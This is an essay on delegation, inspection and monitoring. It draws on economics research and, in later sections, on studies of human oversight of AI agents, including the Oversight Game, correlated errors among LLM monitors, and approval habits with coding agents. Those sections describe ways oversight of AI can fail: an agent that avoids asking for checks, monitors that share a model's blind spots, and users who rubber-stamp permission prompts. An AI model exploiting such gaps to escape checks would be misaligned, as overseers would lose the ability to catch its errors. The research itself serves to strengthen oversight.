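US inspectors usually visit nursing homes unannounced, but the visits follow a roughly regular schedule. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025) found in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that homes reduce their effort after an inspection, when another is unlikely to come soon, and increase it as the next one approaches. Patients' survival follows the same pattern. The researchers estimate that making the timing unpredictable would increase effort as much as doing 10% more inspections. In a 2026 version of the paper, the figure is 12%.

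Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that nursing homes hire more and better staff and admit fewer patients in response to an inspection, but reverse nearly all of these changes as soon as it is over. The inspection ratings still predict which homes are better. Similarly, an announced check may show a delegator which of two delegates is better, even if both are at their best that day.

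#### Making a good record worth keeping

Another way to prevent shirking is to make a good record more valuable to the delegate. *Optimal Dynamic Inspection* (Solan and Zhao, 2017) describes attempts to do this for tax audits. In 1982, Landsberger and Meilijson proposed auditing taxpayers less often after they pass an audit and more often after they fail one. In equilibrium, the lightly audited taxpayers cheat and the heavily audited ones comply, much like the delegate under Dodge's plan. In 1984, Greenberg added a third group, whose members are always audited and never leave it. If taxpayers care enough about the future, even a small risk of being put in this group deters nearly all cheating.

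Solan and Zhao derive the best scheme for an inspector who can check only one of two agents in each period. An agent who breaks the rules gains 1 if unchecked and loses 0.7 if checked. If everyone values each period 90% as much as the one before, two agents who always broke the rules would commit a discounted total of 20 violations. The total falls to about 7.5 under the best scheme with three groups and to 0.36 under Solan and Zhao's.

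In their scheme, an agent earns tokens when the inspector checks him and finds that he has complied, and loses tokens when the inspector checks the other agent. The inspector checks an agent less often when he has more tokens. For a long time, both agents comply to protect their tokens, because after one detected violation an agent is certain to be inspected forever. The inspector eventually rewards one agent with occasional periods without checks, and he breaks the rules during them, but by then the prospect of that reward has prevented many violations.

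A delegator who uses this scheme should give credit only for work she has checked, because a delegate with a hundred unchecked briefs hasn't shown that he can resist temptation. She must also commit to the rules in advance and catch every violation in the work she checks. If she sometimes accuses an honest delegate by mistake, a permanent penalty will eventually fall on nearly everyone.

### Should the delegate know when the next check will come?

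Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, show that whether random checks are better than regular ones depends on what the delegate's work achieves. In their model, a project continues until a breakthrough, such as a discovery, or a breakdown, such as a bankruptcy. Working brings breakthroughs sooner and makes breakdowns less likely. The delegator commits to a policy for timing her inspections and ends the project if an inspection shows that the delegate has ever shirked.

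If the work is mainly meant to achieve a breakthrough, the person delegating it should inspect at regular intervals. If it is mainly meant to prevent a breakdown, she should inspect at random, with the same chance of an inspection at every moment. This is because an inspection can catch a shirker only if the project is still running.

Suppose a research project has a 90% chance of continuing for a month if the researcher shirks, but only a 37% chance if he works, because he may finish it. An inspection fixed for the end of the month would then reach 90% of shirkers and only 37% of honest workers. An inspection at a random time that also reached 37% of honest workers would reach only 85% of shirkers.

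Now suppose that the delegate is guarding a computer network and the percentages are reversed. The project has a 90% chance of lasting the month if he works and a 37% chance if he shirks, because an attacker may bring the network down. A fixed inspection at the end of the month therefore reaches only 37% of shirkers. A randomly timed inspection that reaches honest workers as often as the fixed one does would reach 49% of shirkers, because it sometimes comes early.

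These results assume that inspections always reveal past shirking. If an inspection can miss it, another one soon afterwards will probably miss it too, so the delegator should space inspections out. Regular inspections remain best for breakthroughs. For breakdowns, if inspections are fairly accurate, the best policy is to take a break after each one, with some chance of inspecting as soon as the break ends, and otherwise to inspect at random times at a constant rate from then on. If inspections are very inaccurate, regular timing is best for breakdowns too.

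#### When nobody would notice a skipped check

A delegator who can't commit to future inspections has another reason to use a regular schedule. The delegate will notice if she skips a scheduled inspection, but he can't tell if she skips a random one because he doesn't know when it was due. *Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) shows that regular inspections are best for such a delegator for this reason. She keeps inspecting because he would stop working if she missed one. If she could commit to random inspections, she could spend less on them.

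This seems to conflict with the evidence from nursing homes, where predictable timing lets managers relax between visits. The main difference is how quickly the delegate can repair what the inspector measures. In Wagner and Knoepfle's model, effort affects compliance only after a delay, so a delegate who has neglected his work for months can't be sure of recovering before the next visit. A nursing home, by contrast, can bring in extra staff within days. Regular checks therefore suit work that is slow to repair, such as a building's foundations, better than work that can be fixed quickly, such as the tidiness of the site.

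Wagner and Knoepfle give the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of oversight that became too light. From the early 2000s, the US aviation regulator increasingly let manufacturers certify their own planes to save money, and by 2018 Boeing certified nearly all of its own work. Faulty software then caused two crashes that killed 346 people. A congressional investigation blamed the crashes largely on insufficient oversight. Years without a crash had been weak evidence about how Boeing would behave without inspectors and under pressure from a competitor's new plane.

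### How trust runs down between checks

A good inspection result also becomes less informative as time passes. *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) includes this in a model of a delegator who continually decides whether to keep relying on a delegate. The quality of the delegate's work is either good or bad and changes only occasionally. When a change is possible, more effort from him makes good quality more likely. The delegator learns the quality only by paying for an inspection. She can't commit to future inspections, and her only sanction is to stop relying on him.

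After an inspection shows good quality, the delegator trusts the worker completely and has no reason to inspect again soon. He knows this and makes no effort, so her trust gradually falls. If quality-changing events come once a year on average, her trust falls from 1 to 0.8 in about 2.7 months, even without bad news. When it falls far enough, she begins to inspect at random at a constant rate, and he makes some effort because he might be inspected.

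If her trust starts too low for her to rely on him, he either gives up or works as hard as he can. If he gives up, she never inspects again and the relationship ends. If he works hard, her trust slowly rises, and she inspects as soon as it is high enough to make an inspection worthwhile. The timing of that inspection is predictable, which does no harm because both sides want him to pass.

| Trust | Delegator | Delegate |
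|---|---|---|
| High | Relies on him without inspecting | Makes no effort |
| Falling to a middle level | Inspects at random | Makes some effort |
| Low | Neither relies on him nor inspects | Gives up or works as hard as he can |
| Rising to a middle level | Inspects at once | Has been working as hard as he can |

Achim and Knoepfle find similar cycles in foreign aid, where corruption rises, donors freeze payments, and the recipient government reforms until the aid resumes. They also point out that the US workplace-safety agency leaves at least two years between inspections of the same site.

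Cheaper inspections can make matters worse in this model. The delegator inspects more often, which makes the relationship less valuable to the delegate and may leave him with too little reason to work. This result depends on the delegator being unable to commit to how often she will inspect. If she could commit, she would inspect at a steady rate, he would always work, and she would be better off. The model also leaves out pride, habit and pay for good work, which might each keep a trusted delegate working through the break.

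When the principal's trust is low, the delegate can help by telling her that he is ready for an inspection. She is then less likely to give up on him while he is improving. When her trust is high, his messages don't help her, because he wants to avoid inspection whatever the quality of his work.

### When the delegate asks for a check

An AI agent often knows better than its user which steps are risky, so it could ask for a check when it needs one. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies when this would be safe. At each step, the agent proposes an action and either goes ahead ("play") or asks for oversight ("ask"). At the same time, the human chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The human can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the human has chosen to oversee.

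The paper's main theorem states that if the agent benefits from switching from "ask" to "play" at some step, the switch can't make the human worse off. The theorem assumes that the game is a Markov potential game, in which a single shared function measures how much either player gains by changing its own behaviour. It also assumes that, apart from that shared function, the human doesn't benefit from being asked.

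The easiest way to meet both assumptions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, and then the theorem is obvious, because whatever benefits one benefits the other. Overman and Bayati therefore treat the assumptions as a specification that designers have to meet. A user can't tell from the theorem whether an existing agent meets the specification.

The guarantee also weakens quickly when interests differ. If each player's reward can differ from a shared reward by up to κ per step, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent switches to "play" for its own benefit, where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, that is 40 points. For comparison, the penalty for entering lava in one of the paper's experiments is 50 points.

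A further theorem applies when the two players share a reward that penalises unsafe actions, requests and oversight. If some pair of strategies avoids every unsafe action, then one such pair does so with the least possible oversight. Neither player can then reduce oversight by changing only its own strategy without making an unsafe action possible. The designer must be able to specify which actions are unsafe, which is often the hardest part of overseeing an agent.

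In the lava experiment, an agent had learned a route across a grid before the researchers added lava. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, and replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. After training, the pair reached the goal without touching lava and used oversight on about 28% of steps.

Overman and Bayati also trained two language models on 114 scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email or smart locks, with one model playing the human. On 30 new scenarios, the assistant asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. The training rewards already reflected which steps were risky. The result therefore shows that models can learn to coordinate their checks, but it provides little evidence about whether they would recognise an unfamiliar risk or whether a busy person would respond as reliably.

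#### When the human doesn't take the request seriously

In the Oversight Game, neither player has private information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) extends the game to cases where the agent has private information about the risk and the human has private information about her own priorities. The two still share the same reward.

In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf at speed. The operator gains 430 points on average if the shelf is sound, but loses 840 if a bracket is broken. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a broken bracket, so she expects to gain 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 points and would let the robot go ahead. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is broken. But if she doesn't treat a request for a check as evidence of danger, she will let the robot go ahead even if it asks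 for one. Asking carries a 100-point penalty, so the robot doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses.

If both know that the robot asks only when the bracket is broken, she learns from a request that it is broken and stops the robot. The robot doesn't know whether she minds a collapse more than a delay, but asking is worthwhile if the robot thinks the chance that she does is above 100/840, or about 12%. Her estimate of the danger doesn't affect this threshold. If she ignores what a request implies, she oversees the robot only when she already thinks the chance of danger is above 430/1,270, or about 34%. Tong's main result is that all the avoidable harm in the one-round game occurs when the robot's estimate is above its threshold and her estimate is at or below her threshold.

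Requests stay credible only if they are fairly rare, because an agent that asks permission for everything gives its user almost as little information as one that never asks. Suppose the brackets are broken 5% of the time and the robot always asks when they are. By Tong's figures, if it also asks on more than about 10% of the jobs where the brackets are sound, a request no longer raises the chance of danger above 34%, and the operator should ignore it.

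Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn from what happens, or the robot can keep asking until she takes its requests seriously. Tong shows that asking every time can be better than never asking, even if she ignores the first request. The robot then needs to be slightly more confident that she minds a collapse, because the benefit starts only in the next round. If the next round counts 90% as much as the present one, the confidence it needs rises from 12% to about 13%.

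Tong leaves open whether asking early is better than waiting for her to learn from experience, but in the warehouse it isn't. Even the mildest result of a dangerous retrieval, a normal pick followed by some instability, is twice as likely with a broken bracket as with a sound one. Seeing it raises her estimate from 30% to 46%, so one retrieval is enough to make her oversee the robot next time, and an ignored request would have lost 100 points with no benefit. Asking early is more useful when damage takes a long time to appear, as with a software bug that causes trouble only under heavy use.

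In both games, a delegate that prefers not to ask can avoid every check. So a delegator who isn't sure that a delegate shares her interests should check some of the cases in which it didn't ask. Those checks also show whether it asks when it should. If they turn up serious errors, she has reason to distrust both its work and its decisions not to ask.

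## Who should do the watching?

So far the delegator has done all the checking. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish four arrangements for control of a task, by which they mean monitoring and intervention. The delegator can keep control, give it to the delegate, give it to a third agent, or give it up. The homeowner can look in every evening, ask the painter to inspect his own walls, ask a neighbour to look in, or let the painter work unchecked.

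The painter can inspect his own work more easily than anyone else can, but he may not want to find a fault. Will (1998), in *External vs Internal Monitors*, compares an employee with an outside consultant as monitors of a firm that may need restructuring. In the basic model, the employee is the better monitor if and only if he would gain from a restructuring that the firm needs. The employee is therefore better at detecting a fall in demand that threatens everyone's job, and the consultant is better at detecting overstaffing. By the same reasoning, the painter is a poor inspector if he has to redo bad walls at his own expense and a better one if he depends on the homeowner's recommendation.

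### Trusting the checker

Suppose a colleague offers to check the analyst's briefs for 3 points each, when her own check takes 8 points' worth of her time. The colleague would also find 80% of faulty briefs, but might not bother to look. If t is the probability that the colleague really checks, hiring the colleague gains the analyst

t(1 − p)d(rV − k) − fee.

For a delegate who succeeds 80% of the time, this is 12.8t − 3. Her own check gains 4.8 points, so she should hire the colleague if t is above 0.61. A delegate who succeeds 90% of the time isn't worth checking at 8 points, but he is worth checking at 3 points if t is above 0.47.

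Gryglewicz and Mayer call delegated monitoring a "double agency problem", because the monitor may shirk as well as the person being monitored. A monitor who shirks is hard to spot, because someone who approves every brief unread is right 80% of the time with this delegate and 95% with a better one.

The analyst could pay the checker for each error found. If a careful check takes effort worth 2 points and reveals an error in 16% of briefs, the reward has to be at least 12.5 points. For a delegate who succeeds 95% of the time, the reward has to be at least 50 points, because the checker finds an error in only 4% of his briefs.

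### One monitor for many people

When many people depend on the same work, it is wasteful for each of them to check it. The economist Douglas Diamond used this fact in 1984 to explain why banks exist. Diamond (1996), in *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring*, gives a simpler version, in which delegating the monitoring is worthwhile if

m + D ≤ the smaller of S and n × m.

Here m is the cost of monitoring once, n is the number of people who would otherwise each have to monitor, S is their total loss if nobody monitors, and D is the cost of keeping the monitor honest.

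Suppose 30 clients buy the same brief. Errors in it lose each client 5 points on average, and a check that would prevent the loss takes 8. No client would check alone, so together they lose 150 points. If they all checked, they would use 240. One checker working for all of them would use 8, so hiring one is worthwhile as long as keeping the checker honest takes no more than 142 points.

Diamond's example shows where D comes from. A borrower needs $1 million from 10,000 investors who have $100 each. The project will bring in $1.4 million with 80% probability and $1 million otherwise, but only the borrower will see which. Investors who don't monitor can enforce repayment only by closing the business whenever the borrower pays less than he promised. Closing it would destroy $1 million 20% of the time, so S is $200,000. Monitoring costs $200 per investor, or $2 million if they all do it.

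A banker could monitor on behalf of them all, but they can't see whether he does. They can only threaten to close the bank if it pays them too little. A bank with a single loan would fail whenever the borrower did badly, so the investors would save nothing. A bank with two independent loans can still pay its depositors if one borrower does badly. It fails only if both do, which happens 4% of the time and loses an average of $40,000 per loan. The banker also makes a profit of about $60,800 per loan, which gives him a reason to monitor. D is therefore about $100,800, and delegated monitoring costs about half as much as doing without monitoring. (Diamond gives D as $140,800, apparently by counting the failure of both loans against one. The condition holds either way.)

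With many independent loans, D approaches zero because good and bad luck average out. A delegator can use the same principle to judge a checker by results. If the delegate succeeds 80% of the time, a diligent checker lets through about 4 faulty briefs in 100 and an idle one lets through about 20. If the analyst dismisses any checker who lets through more than 10 in 100, she will dismiss fewer than 1% of diligent checkers and keep fewer than 1% of idle ones. This works only if the errors eventually come to light and are independent. Diamond acknowledges that in practice borrowers tend to default together.

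### When the delegator can't promise to check

A delegator may gain from hiring a monitor even if the monitor is no better or cheaper than she is. *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship* (Strausz, 1997) models a principal and a supervisor who can use the same monitoring technology. Their findings are private, and neither can commit to monitoring. The principal still does better by leaving the monitoring to the supervisor.

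The earlier inspection game illustrates one reason. When the delegator inspected the work herself, catching a shirker saved her only the 40-point wage, so the delegate shirked on 20% of jobs and she gained 8 points per job. Suppose she hires a supervisor who bears the 8-point cost of each inspection and receives 160 points for each shirker caught. The supervisor breaks even when the delegate shirks on 5% of jobs, so the shirking rate falls to that level in equilibrium and the delegator's gain rises to 15.5 points per job. She couldn't have given herself this incentive, because she would gain nothing by paying herself a reward.

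Strausz calls the better control of incentives the incentive effect. Delegating the monitoring also has a commitment effect, because it lets the principal offer a wider range of wages. For example, a principal who has promised a bonus for good work can save money by hiding the evidence that the agent earned it. A supervisor has no reason to hide that evidence, because the principal pays the bonus.

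Large rewards can lead to collusion. If the reward is 160 points, the delegate and the supervisor could agree that the delegate will shirk, get caught and take a share of it. Strausz uses the possibility of collusion to set a limit on rewards. He finds that this weakens the commitment effect, but that delegating the monitoring remains profitable because of the incentive effect.

### Does the monitor catch this delegate's errors?

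An honest, skilled monitor may still miss the errors that matter. Suppose an AI monitor catches 80% of the errors in a test set made up mostly of mistyped figures. The analyst's delegate rarely mistypes anything but tends to use figures that a company has since corrected, and the monitor catches only 30% of those errors. With the other numbers unchanged, the 8-point check is worth much less.

| | Catches 80% | Catches 30% |
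|---|---|---|
| Average gain per faulty brief | 64 | 24 |
| Net gain per check at p = 0.8 | 4.8 | −3.2 |
| Level of trust at which to stop checking | 0.875 | 0.67 |
| Faulty share of approved briefs at p = 0.8 | 4.8% | 14.9% |

Delegating with this check is better than delegating without it only if p is below 0.67, and better than writing the brief herself only if p is above 0.71. No value of p meets both conditions, so the middle band of trust disappears, and the analyst should never use the check when it takes this many points. If it took only 1 point, it would gain her 3.8 points per brief at p = 0.8, but its approval would not be strong evidence that a brief is correct.

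This problem is likely when one language model checks another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. A delegator who replaces both her delegate and her monitor with better models may therefore gain less from monitoring than the models' separate scores suggest.

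Using a different kind of monitor helps only partly. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared monitors that judge claims in writing with probes that read a model's internal activity. With probes, the share of false claims on which two monitors wrongly agreed fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. It fell because the probes were more accurate, not because their errors were less correlated than those of the written judgements. Combining models from different families reduced the correlation but didn't eliminate shared errors. Both models judged the same fixed claims in these tests, and their errors may overlap more when one model judges another's work.

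Planting errors in a brief is a good way to find out whether a checker is looking at all, but a worse way to estimate d, because, as *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) points out, planted flaws may not resemble the errors that models make. The analyst should test the monitor on briefs that the delegate actually got wrong. Ten are enough to distinguish a monitor that catches 80% of such errors from one that catches 30%. The first has a 97% chance of catching at least six of the ten, and the second has a 5% chance. She should collect the ten from clients' complaints or her own thorough rechecks, because a sample of errors that the monitor had found would leave out the ones it misses.

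### How delegates react to a third party

Falk and Kosfeld found that some people do less when a principal restricts them. These people might mind less if someone else imposed the restriction. Burdin, Halliday and Landini (2018), in *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, repeated the version of the experiment with a minimum of 10 points. They also ran a version in which a third player, who received a fixed $5, decided whether to impose the minimum. The table gives the average number of points agents gave up, with 38 agents in the first row and 53 in the second.

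| Who decides | Minimum imposed | Agent left free |
|---|---|---|
| The principal | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| A third party | 18.0 | 12.9 |

Agents gave about the same under the minimum whether the principal or the third party had imposed it. When the principal left them free, 42% gave more than they would have given under the minimum, but only two of the 53 did so when the third party left them free. Burdin and colleagues conclude that agents were rewarding the principal's trust rather than punishing distrust. They suggest that a principal should keep the power to control but not use it, instead of handing it to a neutral third party.

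The evidence for this advice is weak. The difference between 21.2 and 12.9 is only just statistically significant, and the difference between 21.2 and 17.5 could easily be due to chance. The experimenters also chose the third party, so agents had no reason to credit or blame the principal for the arrangement. A delegate may react differently to a monitor the delegator hired. It is clearer that a third party with control should use it, because imposing the minimum raised the average contribution by 5 points.

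### When the delegate delegates

A delegate may pass the task on. Burnett and Oren (2012), in *Sub-delegation and Trust*, give the example of Alice, who asks Bob to book a hotel. Bob asks Charlie, Charlie asks Debbie, and Debbie books a bad one. Alice then has to decide how much to lower her trust in each of them.

Suppose her belief about each of Bob, Charlie and Debbie was Beta(8, 2), which puts p at 0.80. If she counts the booking as a full failure for all three, each p falls to 0.73. If she splits one failure between them, a half to Bob, a third to Charlie and a sixth to Debbie, the values fall to 0.76, 0.77 and 0.79.

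Burnett and Oren simulated six ways of sharing credit and blame. The agents as a group did best when everyone in the chain received the full amount, or when the share decreased along the chain. The second result is surprising because Burnett and Oren begin with the intuition that Bob did nothing wrong and Debbie deserves the most blame. It is probably because Alice needs to predict what will happen if she asks Bob again, which depends on whom he asks.

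Giving everyone full credit is unfair, and agents can exploit it. A group could pass a task around before giving it to someone reliable, and each member would be credited with a full success without doing any work. Decreasing shares prevent this, because each extra link reduces what everyone in the chain receives. The simulation assumes that Alice can see the whole chain, but she often can't.

*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) instead divides responsibility by how much of the decision each agent kept. If Alice hands 80% of the decision to Bob and he passes half of that to Charlie, Bob and Charlie are each responsible for 40%. SBD states that the delegates' responsibility always adds up to 100%, but here it adds up to 80%, because the formula leaves out the 20% that Alice kept. More seriously, if Bob passes the whole task to Charlie, Bob's responsibility is zero, however carelessly he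 chose Charlie.

Tomašev and colleagues take the opposite view. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, they hold B liable to A for everything, including C's mistakes, and B has to seek compensation from C. Their framework classifies monitoring in five ways.

| What varies | Lighter monitoring | More intensive monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What the delegator examines | The result | The work in progress |
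| How she follows progress | By its side effects, such as changed files | By updates from the delegate |
| What she sees of the delegate | Inputs and outputs | Its reasoning and memory |
| How the delegate handles private data | Reveals it | Proves the work correct without revealing it |
| Whom she monitors | The immediate delegate | Agents further along, through signed reports |

The last row matters most for chains, because A may have no contract with C and no way to observe it. B therefore checks C's work and sends A a signed report. A checks both B's work and whether B checked C properly, perhaps by requiring an outside body to certify B's methods. Each extra link is another chance for a check to fail. If each of five agents has a 95% chance of checking the next one properly, there is only a 77% chance that all five do.

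Tomašev and colleagues also propose "liability firebreaks", points in a chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further along or stop and ask a human for new authority. An agent that accepts liability has a reason to find out how good its monitoring is. With the analyst's numbers and p = 0.8, insuring a client against faulty briefs costs an average of 5.6 points per brief if the agent's check catches 80% of errors, and 14.6 if it catches 30%. The incentive works only if the agent, or the company behind it, can pay.

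Tomašev and colleagues don't test any of their proposals, and they work out some in more detail than others. They specify who is liable to whom, what B must send to A, and the two choices at a firebreak. They also write sample messages in which a delegator states what proof of completion it will accept and a delegate bids for a task, though they call their examples "merely illustrative". They only sketch how to certify a monitor, where to put firebreaks, how large a deposit to require and how to settle disputes.

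According to *AI Identity* (2026), once agents delegated to other agents, no production system could establish who had authorised the final action or who was responsible for it. Permissions that narrow at each step, which Tomašev and colleagues also recommend, were not yet used in production. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a log records that agent B requested sensitive data but not that agent A had started the task.

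Signed records could fill that gap, but they wouldn't show whether the work was good. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes signatures that help investigators establish who released an output and whether the previous party in the chain approved the delegation, but not whether the output was harmless. B could sign and send a report without looking at C's work, so A should recheck a random sample of what B approves.

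## How do people choose in practice?

Under the three-band rule, the analyst should write the brief herself when her trust in the delegate is low, delegate it and check the result when her trust is moderate, and delegate it without checking when her trust is high. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) gave people nearly the same three options in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*.

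The participants were 56 people at the Politecnico di Milano, mostly computer science students. Each watched seven short videos of everyday activities and answered a question about the order of events. They then saw an answer that the researchers presented as an AI system's. They rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4 and said what they would do if they wanted a similar video summarised.

| Trust rating | Reject the AI's help | Use it and check | Delegate fully | Share who would check |
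|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 56 | 64 | 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 26 | 109 | 18 | 71% |
| 4 | 0 | 37 | 27 | 58% |
| All 392 trials | 114 | 230 | 48 | 59% |

As trust rises, people move from rejecting help to checking it and then to full delegation, which fits the rule. The share who would check therefore goes up and then down. The bands overlap, as expected in a group whose members differ in skill and in how much they value their time.

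When a person's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high as when it was at their average (95% confidence interval 7 to 31). For someone with an even chance of accepting the AI's help, a one-point rise in trust would raise that chance to about 94%.

The study is a much weaker test of whether people choose well. The choices were hypothetical and checking took no time, so m was effectively zero. When m is zero and a check might catch a correctable error, a delegator should always check, which may be why most people at the highest trust rating still wanted to. Participants also rated their trust just before choosing, which may have made their choices match their ratings more closely. Only 3 to 11 people saw each version of the study. Chiatti and colleagues didn't measure stakes or costs, so we can't tell whether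 anyone switched at the right level of trust.

People also became more willing to delegate as the session went on, although their trust showed no such trend. Each additional task raised the odds of choosing a greater degree of delegation by about 22%, so they roughly tripled between the first task and the seventh. This could be sensible, because a delegator learns less from a check once she has seen more of the delegate's work. But tiredness would have the same effect, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

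### Which actions do people check?

Programmers who use AI coding agents make this kind of choice many times a day, because the agent often asks for permission before changing a file or running a command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 practitioners about these requests and a survey of another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions.

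Most of the reported behavior agrees with the rules on stakes. Nearly all respondents (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 77% looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. About 82% were more willing to approve requests when the agent was working in an isolated environment, where it could do less damage. One interviewee preferred to delete files personally rather than let the agent do it, which makes sense if the person is less likely than the agent to delete the wrong thing.

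About 62% of respondents would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full control of the system. These absolute limits resemble Castelfranchi and Falcone's cap on acceptable damage, and they are reasonable for people who can't estimate a small chance of a disaster.

But a third of respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 42% sometimes skipped the agent's explanation of its reasoning because they were short of time, tired or overloaded with information. An interviewee with three hours to deliver some code said they would test it and ship it without reading any of it.

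Time pressure can justify less checking. If the analyst's time is worth twice as much one day, a check takes 16 points and a correction 20, so she should stop checking when p is above 0.71 instead of 0.875. Tiredness is a weaker reason to check less, because a tired person may approve the rare dangerous request along with the routine ones. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. When participants could set rules in advance, they mostly told the agent to ask them each time, yet they explicitly approved most of the actions in which it overreached.

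A high approval rate doesn't show whether people read the requests they approve. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts, according to a figure that Salerno and colleagues cite. Someone who reads every request and rejects the worst 7% has the same approval rate as someone who rejects 7% at random. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. Software that learns from a tired user's clicks would keep approving the same kinds of requests after the user had rested.

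### Do experienced users check less, or check differently?

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, has records of how people's supervision of it changes with experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.)

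Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, described the rise in interruptions as slight. The rate nearly doubles, but this is only four more interruptions per hundred turns.

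The figures are better evidence that experienced users monitor agents differently than that they monitor them just as much. An agent that doesn't wait for approval can do more in one turn, so people may interrupt more turns while stopping a smaller share of actions. People also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. In a sample of 500,000, about 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrected the agent, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The software requires manual approval by default, so some new users may not have changed the setting yet. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with agents from the start. The records don't show how many errors either group missed.

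Stepping in later is a reasonable strategy if the user can still undo the damage. Only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's interface for developers appeared to be irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). For those few, approval in advance is the only check that helps, and users who approve everything automatically give it up. Some of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees roughly followed this logic, giving blanket approval but keeping certain commands and credentials off-limits.

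Inside Anthropic, people intervened less as the agent improved, as they should under the rules when p rises. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

People were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, which is less reassuring. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving every step takes longer. People can sensibly save that time by checking at a few well-chosen points, as most participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment preferred, but the data on agents' actions don't show whether people do this.

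### Looking without finding the error

A check may fail even when the person puts effort into it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 programmers each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The researchers traced what happened in the 71 cases with a usable result.

| What the programmer did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
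| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

Programmers fixed two more defects in other ways, bringing the total to 28 of 71, or 39%. Overly general checks accounted for the largest share of the defects left unfixed. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should return to zero.

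Some of the programmers deliberately checked less. One said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked a serious task more. Low stakes are a good reason to check less, but someone who knowingly does a quick check should be less sure of the result. Yet in 79% of the cases where programmers missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, and they were almost as confident as when they had found it. Many of them had therefore misjudged how much their checks could detect.

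This mistake could lead someone to delegate and check when another option would be better. If the analyst caught only 42% of faulty briefs, the rate at which these programmers caught defects (30 of 71), monitoring would be her best choice only when p is between 0.67 and 0.76. If she still believed she caught 80%, and her delegate's p were 0.5, she would expect 69 points from delegating and checking but get about 54, when writing the brief herself would have earned her 65. The clinician in the X-ray study, who may have caught only about 9% of the AI's errors, could have made the same mistake if free to choose.

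Programmers fixed 28% of the hidden defects in their first three tasks and 51% in a second round, after seeing their results from the first. They made extra checks in about 92% of cases in both rounds, but in the second their checks were more specific and they were better at recognising what the checks revealed. Their confidence hardly changed between rounds.

Skill at the task mattered more than familiarity with AI. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The finding that programmers check better just after a visible failure is also uncertain, because only six programmers had a correct task between the failure and the next hidden defect.

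Interviews with 12 other AI users in the same paper also show the difference between choosing to save effort and failing to check by mistake. Some users knowingly skipped checks on unimportant work and were content to do so. Others noticed only afterwards that they had skipped checks. One had stopped checking until the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

### Keeping the decision for its own sake

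People delegate too much when they are overconfident in their ability to check the work, and too little when they are overconfident in their ability to do it themselves. Lee and Moray (1994) found that operators of an automated plant weighed their trust in the automatic controls against their confidence in controlling the plant themselves. This is close to comparing p with q, and operators can choose wrongly if they misjudge either one.

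Some people also like to be in control, even when it costs them money. In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), people bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's answer to a different one. They first estimated the chance that each answer would be right. If they had wanted only to maximise their expected winnings, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of choices, but they did so in 64.9%. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to keep control.

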